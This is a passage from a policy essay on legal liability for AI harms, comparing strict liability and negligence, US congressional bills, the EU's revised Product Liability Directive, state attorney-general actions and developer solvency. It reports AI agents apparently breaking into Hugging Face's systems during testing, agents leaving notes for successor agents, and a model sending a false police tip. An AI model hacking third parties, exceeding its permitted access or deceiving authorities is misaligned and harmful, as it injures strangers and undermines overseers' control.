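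Weil acknowledges that strict liability has limits. If one company publishes research that leads its rivals to rush out careless products, people harmed by those products have no realistic claim against the first company. A developer could also move abroad and keep few assets in the countries where its models do harm. Weil would add punitive damages for near misses to address disasters too large for a company to pay for.

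### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability. One reason is that negligence applies to the same foundation model whether it is used as a chatbot or as an agent running a company's computers, without a court having to decide which category the model belongs in. He also argues that negligence takes better account of benefits to people who don't pay the developer.

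Suppose that in the earlier example, the developer earns $1.5 million a year from its model after paying for both precautions. The model also gives strangers $6 million a year in benefits that the developer can't charge for, perhaps by finding flaws in free software that millions of people use. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay $2 million a year for the remaining harm, so it would lose $500,000 a year and withdraw the model. Society would then lose a net benefit of $5.5 million a year.

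Under negligence, the developer would keep the model on the market but take only the first precaution. The net benefit would be $3.5 million out of a possible $5.5 million. A government could get the full amount by combining strict liability with a subsidy of at least $500,000, but it would have to know roughly how large the uncollected benefits were.

Weil's reply about prices therefore works only if developers can collect most of the benefits they create. They probably can when a model writes code for paying companies, but less so when it helps with basic science. No one has measured this well enough to settle the disagreement.

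Insolvency, which Ramakrishnan also discusses, can favour negligence too. Suppose the developer has only $300 million. Without precautions, its expected payment is 1% of that, or $3 million. Under strict liability, the first precaution halves the expected payment, saving the developer $1.5 million, which is less than the precaution's $2 million cost. Under negligence, the same precaution can remove the liability altogether, saving the developer the full $3 million as long as a careless developer has to pay everything it has.

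Ramakrishnan wants judges to adjust negligence law by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer can sue without identifying the faulty part, because new brakes don't normally fail. Similarly, he would let a claimant take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely comparable to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect.

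This doctrine addresses the problem of the hidden precaution well. If an agent broke into a stranger's computer, the stranger would not have to discover that the engineers ignored a strange test result. The developer could more easily persuade the jury that it had been careful if it had taken the second precaution and kept a record. It would take that precaution if the doctrine gave claimants more than a one-in-three chance of winning when the precaution was missing.

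The doctrine would help less when a model does what a malicious user asks, since the model may not have malfunctioned. A developer that convinced the jury would also pay nothing, leaving an innocent victim with the loss.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to widen the duty of care. Negligence law compensates people most readily for physical injury or property damage, and often rejects claims for purely financial loss or distress. He would allow these claims when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as tricking someone out of their savings.

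Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers applies to both negligence and strict liability, but in different ways. Under negligence, an engineer's memo about a risk may be the claimant's best evidence that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the memo matters less because the developer pays whether or not it knew about the risk. But claimants must still prove that the model caused the harm, which is harder if the company keeps few logs.

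Strict liability seems the better choice when an AI agent harms a stranger without being told to, because the most important precautions are taken inside the company and the stranger can do very little to avoid the harm. The case for negligence is stronger when a user deliberately misuses a model that is valuable to millions of other people.

### Whether courts would change the standard themselves

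Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers. One obstacle is that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires the activity to be uncommon, and AI is now in everyday use. Weil's supporters can answer that only a handful of companies train frontier models, even if millions of people use them. A judge could accept either description, but the cautious choice would be to apply negligence and leave larger changes to legislators. If judges do that, strict liability will mostly depend on legislation such as the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

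The policy writer Dean Ball objects to making liability the main tool, whichever legal standard applies. Judges and juries decide one case at a time, after the harm has happened, and often in different states with different laws. A developer could learn what counted as reasonable care only by losing a lawsuit. Ball has instead proposed that private bodies certify developers under government supervision. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

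This objection is more convincing against negligence than against strict liability, under which developers don't have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. They would still be uncertain about causation and the size of awards. But a certified developer would have little financial reason to take any precaution that the certifier had not thought of.

### How published standards affect reasonable care

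Courts often decide what was reasonable by looking at what others in the industry do. A published standard makes this easier. A claimant can use a developer's failure to follow the standard as evidence of negligence, and a developer can cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. If a statute makes the standard compulsory, many American courts will treat a breach as negligence in itself.

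Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. This partly answers Weil's worry about best practices. However, anyone could buy a radio, whereas a court may find no comparable precaution for an unsolved problem in AI safety.

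A standard can also help courts check precautions that would otherwise be hidden. If it required developers to investigate strange test results and keep signed records, a court could ask for the records, and negligence liability would lead developers to take both precautions in the example. A standard could not do this for a precaution that only the developer had thought of.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government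 and developers could then argue about reasonable care before an accident, while there was still time to prevent it.

Developers' own promises may also affect their liability. At the end of September, AI executives signed a White House document setting out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That wording suggests the document created no legal duty, but a claimant could still ask why a company left out a control that its own chief executive had endorsed. One risk is that companies will respond with vaguer promises.

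### Whether richer developers should meet a higher standard

Reasonable care does not normally depend on a defendant's wealth. A driver who cannot afford to repair the brakes is as dangerous as one who chooses not to, and should not be on the road. Likewise, a start-up that cannot afford a $2 million safeguard has no right to expose strangers to the risk it would reduce.

A developer's resources affect what a precaution costs. A company with spare chips and a large safety team might run a test for $1 million, while a start-up would pay $6 million. If the test prevents $3 million of expected harm, only the large company is careless to skip it. The large company probably also has more users, so each improvement prevents more harm. Courts also expect defendants to use any special knowledge they have, so a developer that saw a danger in its own tests could not excuse itself by saying that nobody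 else in the industry knew.

Richer developers will therefore usually have to do more under the ordinary standard. A special rule that demanded extra care above some level of revenue would force them to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Courts might also infer from such a rule that small laboratories can take less care, although a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when its developer is poor. Strict liability largely avoids the question of how much care to require, because each developer pays for the harm it causes and decides for itself which precautions are worth taking.

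### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several liability rules for AI, and none had become law. They differ mainly in whether a careful developer can still be liable.

| Proposal | Status | Whom it binds | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers of AI agents | The agent caused harm; reasonable care is no defence |
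| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, announced October 2026 | Operators and developers of AI agents | For operators, knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage; for developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, late 2026 | Developers | The model took an unintended action against a third party |
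| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 | Developers, and deployers in some cases | A careless or defective design, a poor warning, a broken promise or a product that was dangerous when sold |

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The CLAIM Act is therefore the closest of the four to Weil's position, and the most likely to lead developers to take the hidden precaution.

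The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The bill would impose both criminal and civil liability, according to the Chinese-language *US Senators Push AI Agent Liability Bill* (Ye, 2026). The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

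Shortly before announcing the bill, Hawley spoke of making AI firms liable for "reckless" design. The part of the bill that covers developers, as Ye describes it, sets a lower bar that looks much like negligence. Proving that a developer should have known its agent could hack will often be easy, because frontier companies test for this ability and publish the results. Most of the argument would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, so the bill would still not induce the second precaution if courts could not see it. Criminal punishment for something so close to ordinary carelessness is also unusual, and juries might be reluctant to convict.

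According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

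Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". If a user tells an agent to break into a bank, the user intended the break-in, so the developer might not be liable under this rule. If the agent breaks into the bank while trying to book a holiday, the developer probably would be. This line is sensible because it applies the stricter rule when the stranger has nobody else to blame. But a gym customer who loses a place on a waiting list could face a long argument about whether "move me up the list" was an instruction to remove other people from it.

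OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face intrusion under any of the first three proposals, provided that the final text covered agents still in testing. The CLAIM Act would require Hugging Face to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses. The SAFE AI Act would also require it to show that the intrusion was unintended, which OpenAI would be unlikely to dispute. The Hawley and Murphy bill would require evidence that the safeguards were unreasonable, and OpenAI's decision to restart its tests two days after a serious alert could provide that evidence. If there had been no alert, a careful developer would still be liable under the CLAIM Act but probably not under the Hawley and Murphy bill.

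### Can existing liability law replace safety rules?

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Former White House AI adviser David Sacks has made a similar argument. Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

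This position has some merit because liability law already exists in every state and leaves technical decisions to the companies that understand the technology. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could make AI companies answer for harm in civil courts. He praised judge-made law for adapting to new situations. But according to Roll Call, he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently did not think existing law was enough.

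Bessent's sentence fits strict liability much better than existing law, under which claimants must usually prove carelessness or a defect. If the administration wants developers to pay for harm caused by whatever they build, the CLAIM Act would come closer to achieving that than existing law does.

Criminal law has a different gap. The main hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted without human instructions. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Justice Department can't intervene effectively unless somebody has broken a law it enforces.

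Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. Few precedents show who must pay when an agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Courts may eventually answer these questions, but only after people have been hurt and have paid to sue. If the defendants settle, as they did in Megan Garcia's case, a lawsuit may leave the questions unanswered.

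Relying on courts also makes published standards more important, because judges need some guide to what reasonable care involves. But the administration has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened companies that delayed but did not specify the consequences. Its legal authority is doubtful for at least some incidents, because current law does not require AI companies to report when attackers hack or exploit their frontier models, according to Ohm's testimony as reported by Ye. People harmed in an undisclosed incident may never learn that they have a claim, whichever liability standard applies.

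## Giving victims and public enforcers the means to bring a case

Damages deter a developer only if the people it harms can collect them. Suppose a developer could spend $4 million a year on a precaution that prevents $5 million a year in expected harm. If victims recovered all the damages they were owed, the precaution would save the developer $5 million, so the developer would take it. If victims won only half the cases they should, the precaution would save $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer would not take it.

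The $2 million safeguard from the earlier example would still be worth buying at that rate. The developer would drop it only if victims recovered less than 40% of their losses, whereas the $4 million precaution is worth buying only if they recover at least 80%. Weak enforcement therefore leads developers to drop expensive precautions first.

The recovery rate can fall to about one half even when courts are not hostile to victims. If 80% of victims find out that an AI system was involved, 75% of those find a lawyer and 80% of those win, only 48% of all victims are paid. Doubling the damages would restore the developer's incentive, but the other 52% would still get nothing. American courts usually reserve extra damages for outrageous conduct, which victims would also have to prove.

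### What a claimant needs

Most of what a claimant needs is in somebody else's hands, often the defendant's.

| What the claimant needs | Who usually has it | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that an AI system was involved | Developer or deployer | A duty to report incidents |
| Logs of what the system did | Developer, deployer or cloud host; for a downloaded model, whoever ran it | Orders to preserve and disclose records |
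| Test results and warnings from staff | Developer | Disclosure orders, protection for whistleblowers |
| Expert analysis | A small number of researchers, many of whom work for developers | Presumptions, inference from the event itself |
| Money for years of litigation | Law firms and public enforcers | Contingency fees, class actions |

A disclosure order makes the defendant hand over documents. In the United States, both sides can usually demand documents once a suit survives the defendant's first attempt to have it dismissed, so the claimant needs some facts before she can ask for the rest. A parent may find the chatbot's conversations on a child's phone, but the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would have seen only that it was gone.

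Under a presumption, the court treats something as true unless the defendant disproves it. This helps when the evidence is technical and the defendant understands it better. Even without a statute, courts have long been able to infer fault from the accident itself when an accident of that kind rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In Axios, Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the car's data.

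An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer looks much like the car at the red light, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would apply in a similar way. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice is a harder case, because even a carefully built model sometimes makes mistakes. The condition about control is also hard to apply when a developer, a deployer and a user each controlled part of the system.

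Lack of money can stop a victim from bringing a claim that the evidence supports. Under a contingency fee, a lawyer takes a share of the award and earns nothing if the case fails. Suppose a law firm takes a third of any award, expects to spend $600,000 on a case and has a 50% chance of winning. To break even on average, it needs an award of at least $3.6 million. If a presumption cut the expected spending to $300,000 and raised the chance of winning to 75%, the firm would need only $1.2 million. Rules of evidence therefore affect which victims can find a lawyer, not just which ones win.

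Many claims for AI harms will be worth far less than $1.2 million. A class action lets one case decide the claims of many people, so a law firm could take on 100,000 losses of $50 each. Class actions work well when one faulty update injured everyone in the same way, but badly for suicides or mental illness, where the court has to examine each person's history. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that private firms can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Congress is deadlocked. But a firm paid from awards will choose cases by their likely value, which may differ from their importance to the public.

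Users may have given up their right to sue in court when they accepted a product's terms. Many companies' terms send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. An arbitrator's decision is usually confidential, so later claimants cannot learn from it. A state ban on such clauses would probably fail, because federal arbitration law overrides many state restrictions. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment. A similar exception for death and injury caused by AI would help users. Injured people who never accepted the terms need it less, because the terms generally do not bind them.

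### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, combines several of these measures. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, so claimants may have to argue over whether a later update turned an old chatbot into a new product.

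The directive defines software as a product, even when a company gives it away. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. As long as the manufacturer controls the software, it stays responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

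Several provisions suit the long chain of companies behind an AI product. If a company builds a defective model into another product with that product manufacturer's consent, the victim can claim the full loss from either the manufacturer or the model's developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so an injured person in Lyon may not have to pursue a company in San Francisco. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

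A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has a stronger right to disclosure, which Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls the directive's most significant innovation. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential and can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when it consists of millions of lines of logs.

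The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use

If a claimant's damage is typical of a defect that is present, the court presumes that the defect caused it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, a claimant can obtain a presumption of the defect, the causal link or both by showing that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

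Suppose a family asks an AI agent to tidy a hard drive and it deletes ten years of photographs. The family can argue that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees, it would presume that the agent was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the loss, because lost files are typical of such a defect. The developer would no longer win merely because the family could not explain how the model worked, but it could still answer with logs showing that someone had told the agent to delete everything.

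### What the directive leaves out

If the same agent deleted a dentist's patient records, the dentist could not claim under the directive, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. It also excludes property used exclusively for work. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Hugging Face, as a company, would therefore have to rely on other law, as would a person whom an agent tricked out of their savings.

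The directive would also have done little about harm during internal testing, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that covers AI testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

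Developers have a further defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This could matter a great deal for AI, because researchers still lack reliable ways to find every dangerous tendency in a model. The defence makes liability under the directive less strict where a developer has the best chance of discovering something new. But a developer can't use it merely because it never looked, since the defect must have been impossible to discover. Finland is keeping its long-standing rule against this defence, while Germany allows it for AI, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

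The disclosure rule seems to have a gap. A defendant must disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never kept logs may have nothing to withhold and may avoid the presumption for withholding evidence. The claimant could still argue that the missing logs made proof excessively difficult, but would also have to show that a defect was likely. A legislature could close the gap by requiring developers of agents to keep logs for a set period and presuming a defect when the logs are missing. The EU's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, but recent amendments delayed a core part of the act. Such delays also leave claimants with fewer mandatory safety rules whose breach would create a presumption.

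The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault easier to prove in claims outside product liability, including claims by businesses. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the product directive already cover some aspects of liability.

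Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued in an interview a few days earlier that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation without the withdrawn directive. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, thinks Europe needs less regulation because its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Her concern is a stronger argument against paperwork that every start-up has to complete than against giving Hugging Face the evidence rules that help consumers sue over defective products.

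### Which countries are ready

EU directives do not apply directly in disputes between private parties, so each country has to pass its own law (Covington, 2025). Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to sue under the old national law, although judges there should interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

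National laws will also differ in how much they help claimants, even though the directive is supposed to make them uniform. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier to show excessive difficulty. The Belgian government accepts that the new disclosure duty goes further than Belgium's existing rules. Claimants who can choose where to sue will look for the country where it is easiest to bring a case.

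### State attorneys general

Public enforcers can avoid some of the obstacles that stop private claimants. In the United States, each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can usually investigate companies and sue them under consumer-protection law. They do not have to find a victim whose own loss is large enough to pay for the case.

On 3 August 2026, after the July intrusion into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI. They listed eleven categories of records to preserve, including records of earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, concerns about testing, and notes that an agent had apparently left for its successors. They also asked the company to stop certain hacking tests until it could run them responsibly, and demanded protection for whistleblowers.

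A letter like this puts the company on notice that a lawsuit may follow, so even though it is not a court order, a court could later penalise the company for destroying relevant records. Preserving those records could also help private claimants, who may be able to demand them in their own cases.

Alabama went further on 20 August, when its Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), ordering OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 14 September. The office demanded the names of everyone involved in the tests, a description of the safety measures, every staff complaint about the safety of testing, and documents showing the losses that anyone had suffered. For any record that no longer existed, OpenAI had to state who destroyed it, when and why. An attorney general can make such demands before deciding whether to sue, whereas a private claimant would normally have to file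 a suit and get past a motion to dismiss first.

The subpoena's legal basis may be narrower than its list of requests. The subpoena relies on Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and the office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), says the aim is to find out whether OpenAI broke that act and other consumer-protection laws. OpenAI could argue that a failed internal test did not deceive any consumer. The state would have a better case if the company had told customers that its testing was secure while staff were warning that it was not.

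The lawsuits that followed also rely on consumer protection. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to the chatbot, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

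OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That might weaken the case for ordering further changes, but not the case for penalties over earlier events.

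The size of a penalty can depend on how a court counts violations. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a court counted each of 100,000 users as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. If it counted each misleading advertisement, the total might be trivial. Developers cannot easily predict what a violation will cost, which makes penalties a cruder incentive than damages.

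Even so, they can fill the gap that private suits leave. In the example at the start of this section, victims won half their cases, so the precaution would save the developer $2.5 million in expected damages. If it would also avoid $2 million in expected penalties, the total saving would be $4.5 million, and the developer would spend the $4 million that the precaution costs. The victims who lost their cases would still get nothing unless the state won compensation for them.

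### Who does the work for the states

Legal powers are of limited use to an office that cannot analyse what it receives. According to a press report quoted in the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI's evaluations generate so much data that the company's employees sometimes struggle to keep up. If OpenAI complied fully with Alabama's subpoena, it could send more material than the lawyers reviewing it can handle.

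Three months before the intrusion became public, the Iowa attorney general's office asked the state's Executive Council for permission to hire a private law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, to investigate OpenAI (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026). The office expected claims that no court had decided, a great deal of time and labour, numerous depositions and a search for experts. It proposed to pay the firm by contingency fee, so even a state government with subpoena power planned to finance its case much as an injured individual would.

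The request is evidence about only one office, and larger states may have their own technologists. But it suggests that new legal powers will achieve less than lawmakers hope if nobody pays for people who can read the logs. Fifteen states could share one technical team instead of each hiring its own experts. CAISI has suitable skills, but the earlier comparison of budgets showed that it has hardly enough money for its existing work.

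Contingency fees create a conflict of interest when a state hires a private law firm to bring a case. The firm takes a share of the money recovered but earns nothing from an order that makes a chatbot safer, so it may prefer a large payment to such an order. States can reduce the problem by having the attorney general decide whether to settle and by paying the firm by the hour for work on safety orders.

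Joint action has worked against a large technology firm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, and promised stronger safety measures. Fortune reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company has good reason to want its rivals to accept the same costly restrictions it has accepted.

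### Weak suits and costly settlements

Businesses object that making claims easier to bring will encourage weak ones. The European Justice Forum, a group that represents business interests, has asked the European Commission to clarify the directive's presumptions. At a meeting it held in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

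A broad disclosure order can push a company to pay more to settle a weak claim, because it makes the defence more expensive even if the documents don't help the claimant. Suppose a claimant demands $2 million and has a 10% chance of winning, so the company's expected loss from the claim is $200,000. If the defence would cost another $500,000, the company would save money on average by settling for anything below $700,000.

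These settlements also do little to make AI safer. If a developer settles weak claims however careful it has been, being more careful won't reduce what it pays on them, so they give it no reason to take more precautions. Suppose new rules raise the share of good cases that victims win from 50% to 90%, but also bring $1 million a year in weak settlements. The $4 million precaution now saves the developer $4.5 million in damages, so the developer takes it. But society gains only $1 million from the precaution, and the extra legal costs on both sides could easily use that up.

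Making cases easier to bring is much more worthwhile where few victims recover anything today. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm. If strangers harmed by an AI agent win only 10% of the cases they should win, the developer will refuse the precaution, because it would save only $500,000 in damages. At 30%, it would save $1.5 million, so the developer would take it and society would gain $4 million a year. This favours starting with harm to strangers and harm inside systems that only the developer can examine, rather than making every complaint about a chatbot easier to bring.

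It also favours devices that help good claims more than bad ones. Presumptions based on missing logs or an obvious malfunction do this. A careful developer can cheaply avoid the first by keeping logs. A presumption based on complexity is riskier because all large models are complex, even those built carefully. The directive limits this risk by requiring claimants to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and a national law that dropped this condition would deserve much of the criticism.

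An early review by a neutral expert might filter out weak AI cases better than making the loser pay the winner's legal costs, as many countries do. The loser-pays rule would deter a family with a good case but modest savings, because they could lose their home if the judge disagreed. Under the alternative, the court would appoint the expert and both sides would help to fund the review. The expert could examine the logs on the developer's own machines, which would be cheaper than copying them for two teams of lawyers and would keep other customers' conversations private. A claimant whose case then looked hopeless could stop before either side had spent $500,000.

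## Checking that the liable party can pay

Making cases easier to win achieves little if the losing developer has no money. As Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), this affects safety as well as compensation. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the threat of a larger judgment gives them no more reason to be careful. Shavell calls anyone who can't pay for all the harm they cause judgment-proof, including companies that could pay part of the damages. Such companies take too few precautions and take on risky projects they would avoid if they expected to pay for all the harm.

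### A test for any developer

Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth taking.

A developer with $131 billion, the higher of the two estimates of Anthropic's money on hand in October 2026, could pay for the whole loss. Under strict liability, it would take the precaution because doing so would save it $25 million a year in expected damages. A developer with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it only $2.5 million a year. It would leave the precaution out, although its model is just as dangerous.

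The break-even point is $20 billion in assets, which is the yearly cost of the precaution ($10 million) divided by the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident (0.05 percentage points). The size of the loss does not affect this figure as long as the loss exceeds the developer's assets. A regulator could therefore run the test without knowing whether a catastrophe would cost $50 billion or $500 billion, but would still have to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk.

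A developer can pass the test for one precaution and fail it for another. If the precaution cost $20 million, it would still be worth taking, but the break-even point would rise to $40 billion. Only a developer that could pay the full $50 billion would have a reason to take every worthwhile precaution. Even a developer that passes may be unable to compensate victims in full. A developer with $25 billion would take the $10 million precaution, but if the accident happened anyway, its victims would be left $25 billion short.

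Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. In this example, negligence would lower the break-even point to $10 billion if a court could tell whether the developer had taken the precaution. But according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when care requires spending money rather than effort. One reason may be that the money a company spends on safety partly comes out of what its victims could collect if it went bankrupt. With a 0.1% chance of an accident, that effect would be tiny.

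A developer too poor to pay for the harm it might cause may also release a model that nobody should release. If the model earned $20 million a year before accident costs, and the precaution cost $10 million and left $25 million of expected harm, society would lose money on the model even with the precaution. But the developer with $5 billion would skip the precaution, expect to pay $5 million in damages and keep $15 million. Even if a regulator forced it to take the precaution, it would release the model because it would expect to make $7.5 million.

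A legislature could ban developers with less than $50 billion in assets. Shavell objects that minimum-asset rules exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. For example, a developer with $5 billion could easily cover an expected harm of $25 million a year if its model earned enough. This is an argument for requiring insurance instead.

### Which developers fall short

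For comparison, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table uses the balances given earlier to show how much of a loss each developer could pay from cash and securities alone.

| Loss | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI | A start-up with $5 billion |
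|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $50 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| $125 billion | 100% | 98% | 58% | 4% |
| $16 trillion | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The largest developers could therefore pay judgments for most of the harms that people have sued over so far. OpenAI's ability to pay is less certain than the table suggests, because the balance listed is older and the company expects to run down its cash.

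Smaller companies can be judgment-proof even for ordinary harms, as with the bankrupt Character.AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes young companies that sell AI legal advice. They can serve thousands of users cheaply, but might be unable to pay for even a fraction of the damage if the software made the same mistake for everyone. If 10,000 users each lost $5,000, a company with $2 million could pay them only 4% of their losses.

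A developer's owners may have more to lose than the company's cash. If a judgment bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders would lose a business that investors expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion or more, so they have a reason to care about losses far larger than the company's cash. But much of this value might disappear after a disaster whatever the courts did, and liability would then add little deterrence.

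### What victims could collect

A company's cash is a poor guide to how much it could pay victims, because others also have claims on it. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims are usually unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes each of them. Suppliers whose contracts the company has broken are generally in the same group. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts come to more than three times its cash, so suppliers' claims could reduce what victims receive.

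Suppose a company had $120 billion in cash, nothing else worth selling and $440 billion of contracts to rent computers, then lost a $50 billion lawsuit and went bankrupt. The suppliers could rent their computers to somebody else, so perhaps they would claim only half the value of the contracts, or $220 billion. The victims would hold $50 billion of the $270 billion in claims, so their share of the cash would be about $22 billion, or 44 cents on the dollar, even though the company had more than twice what it owed them.

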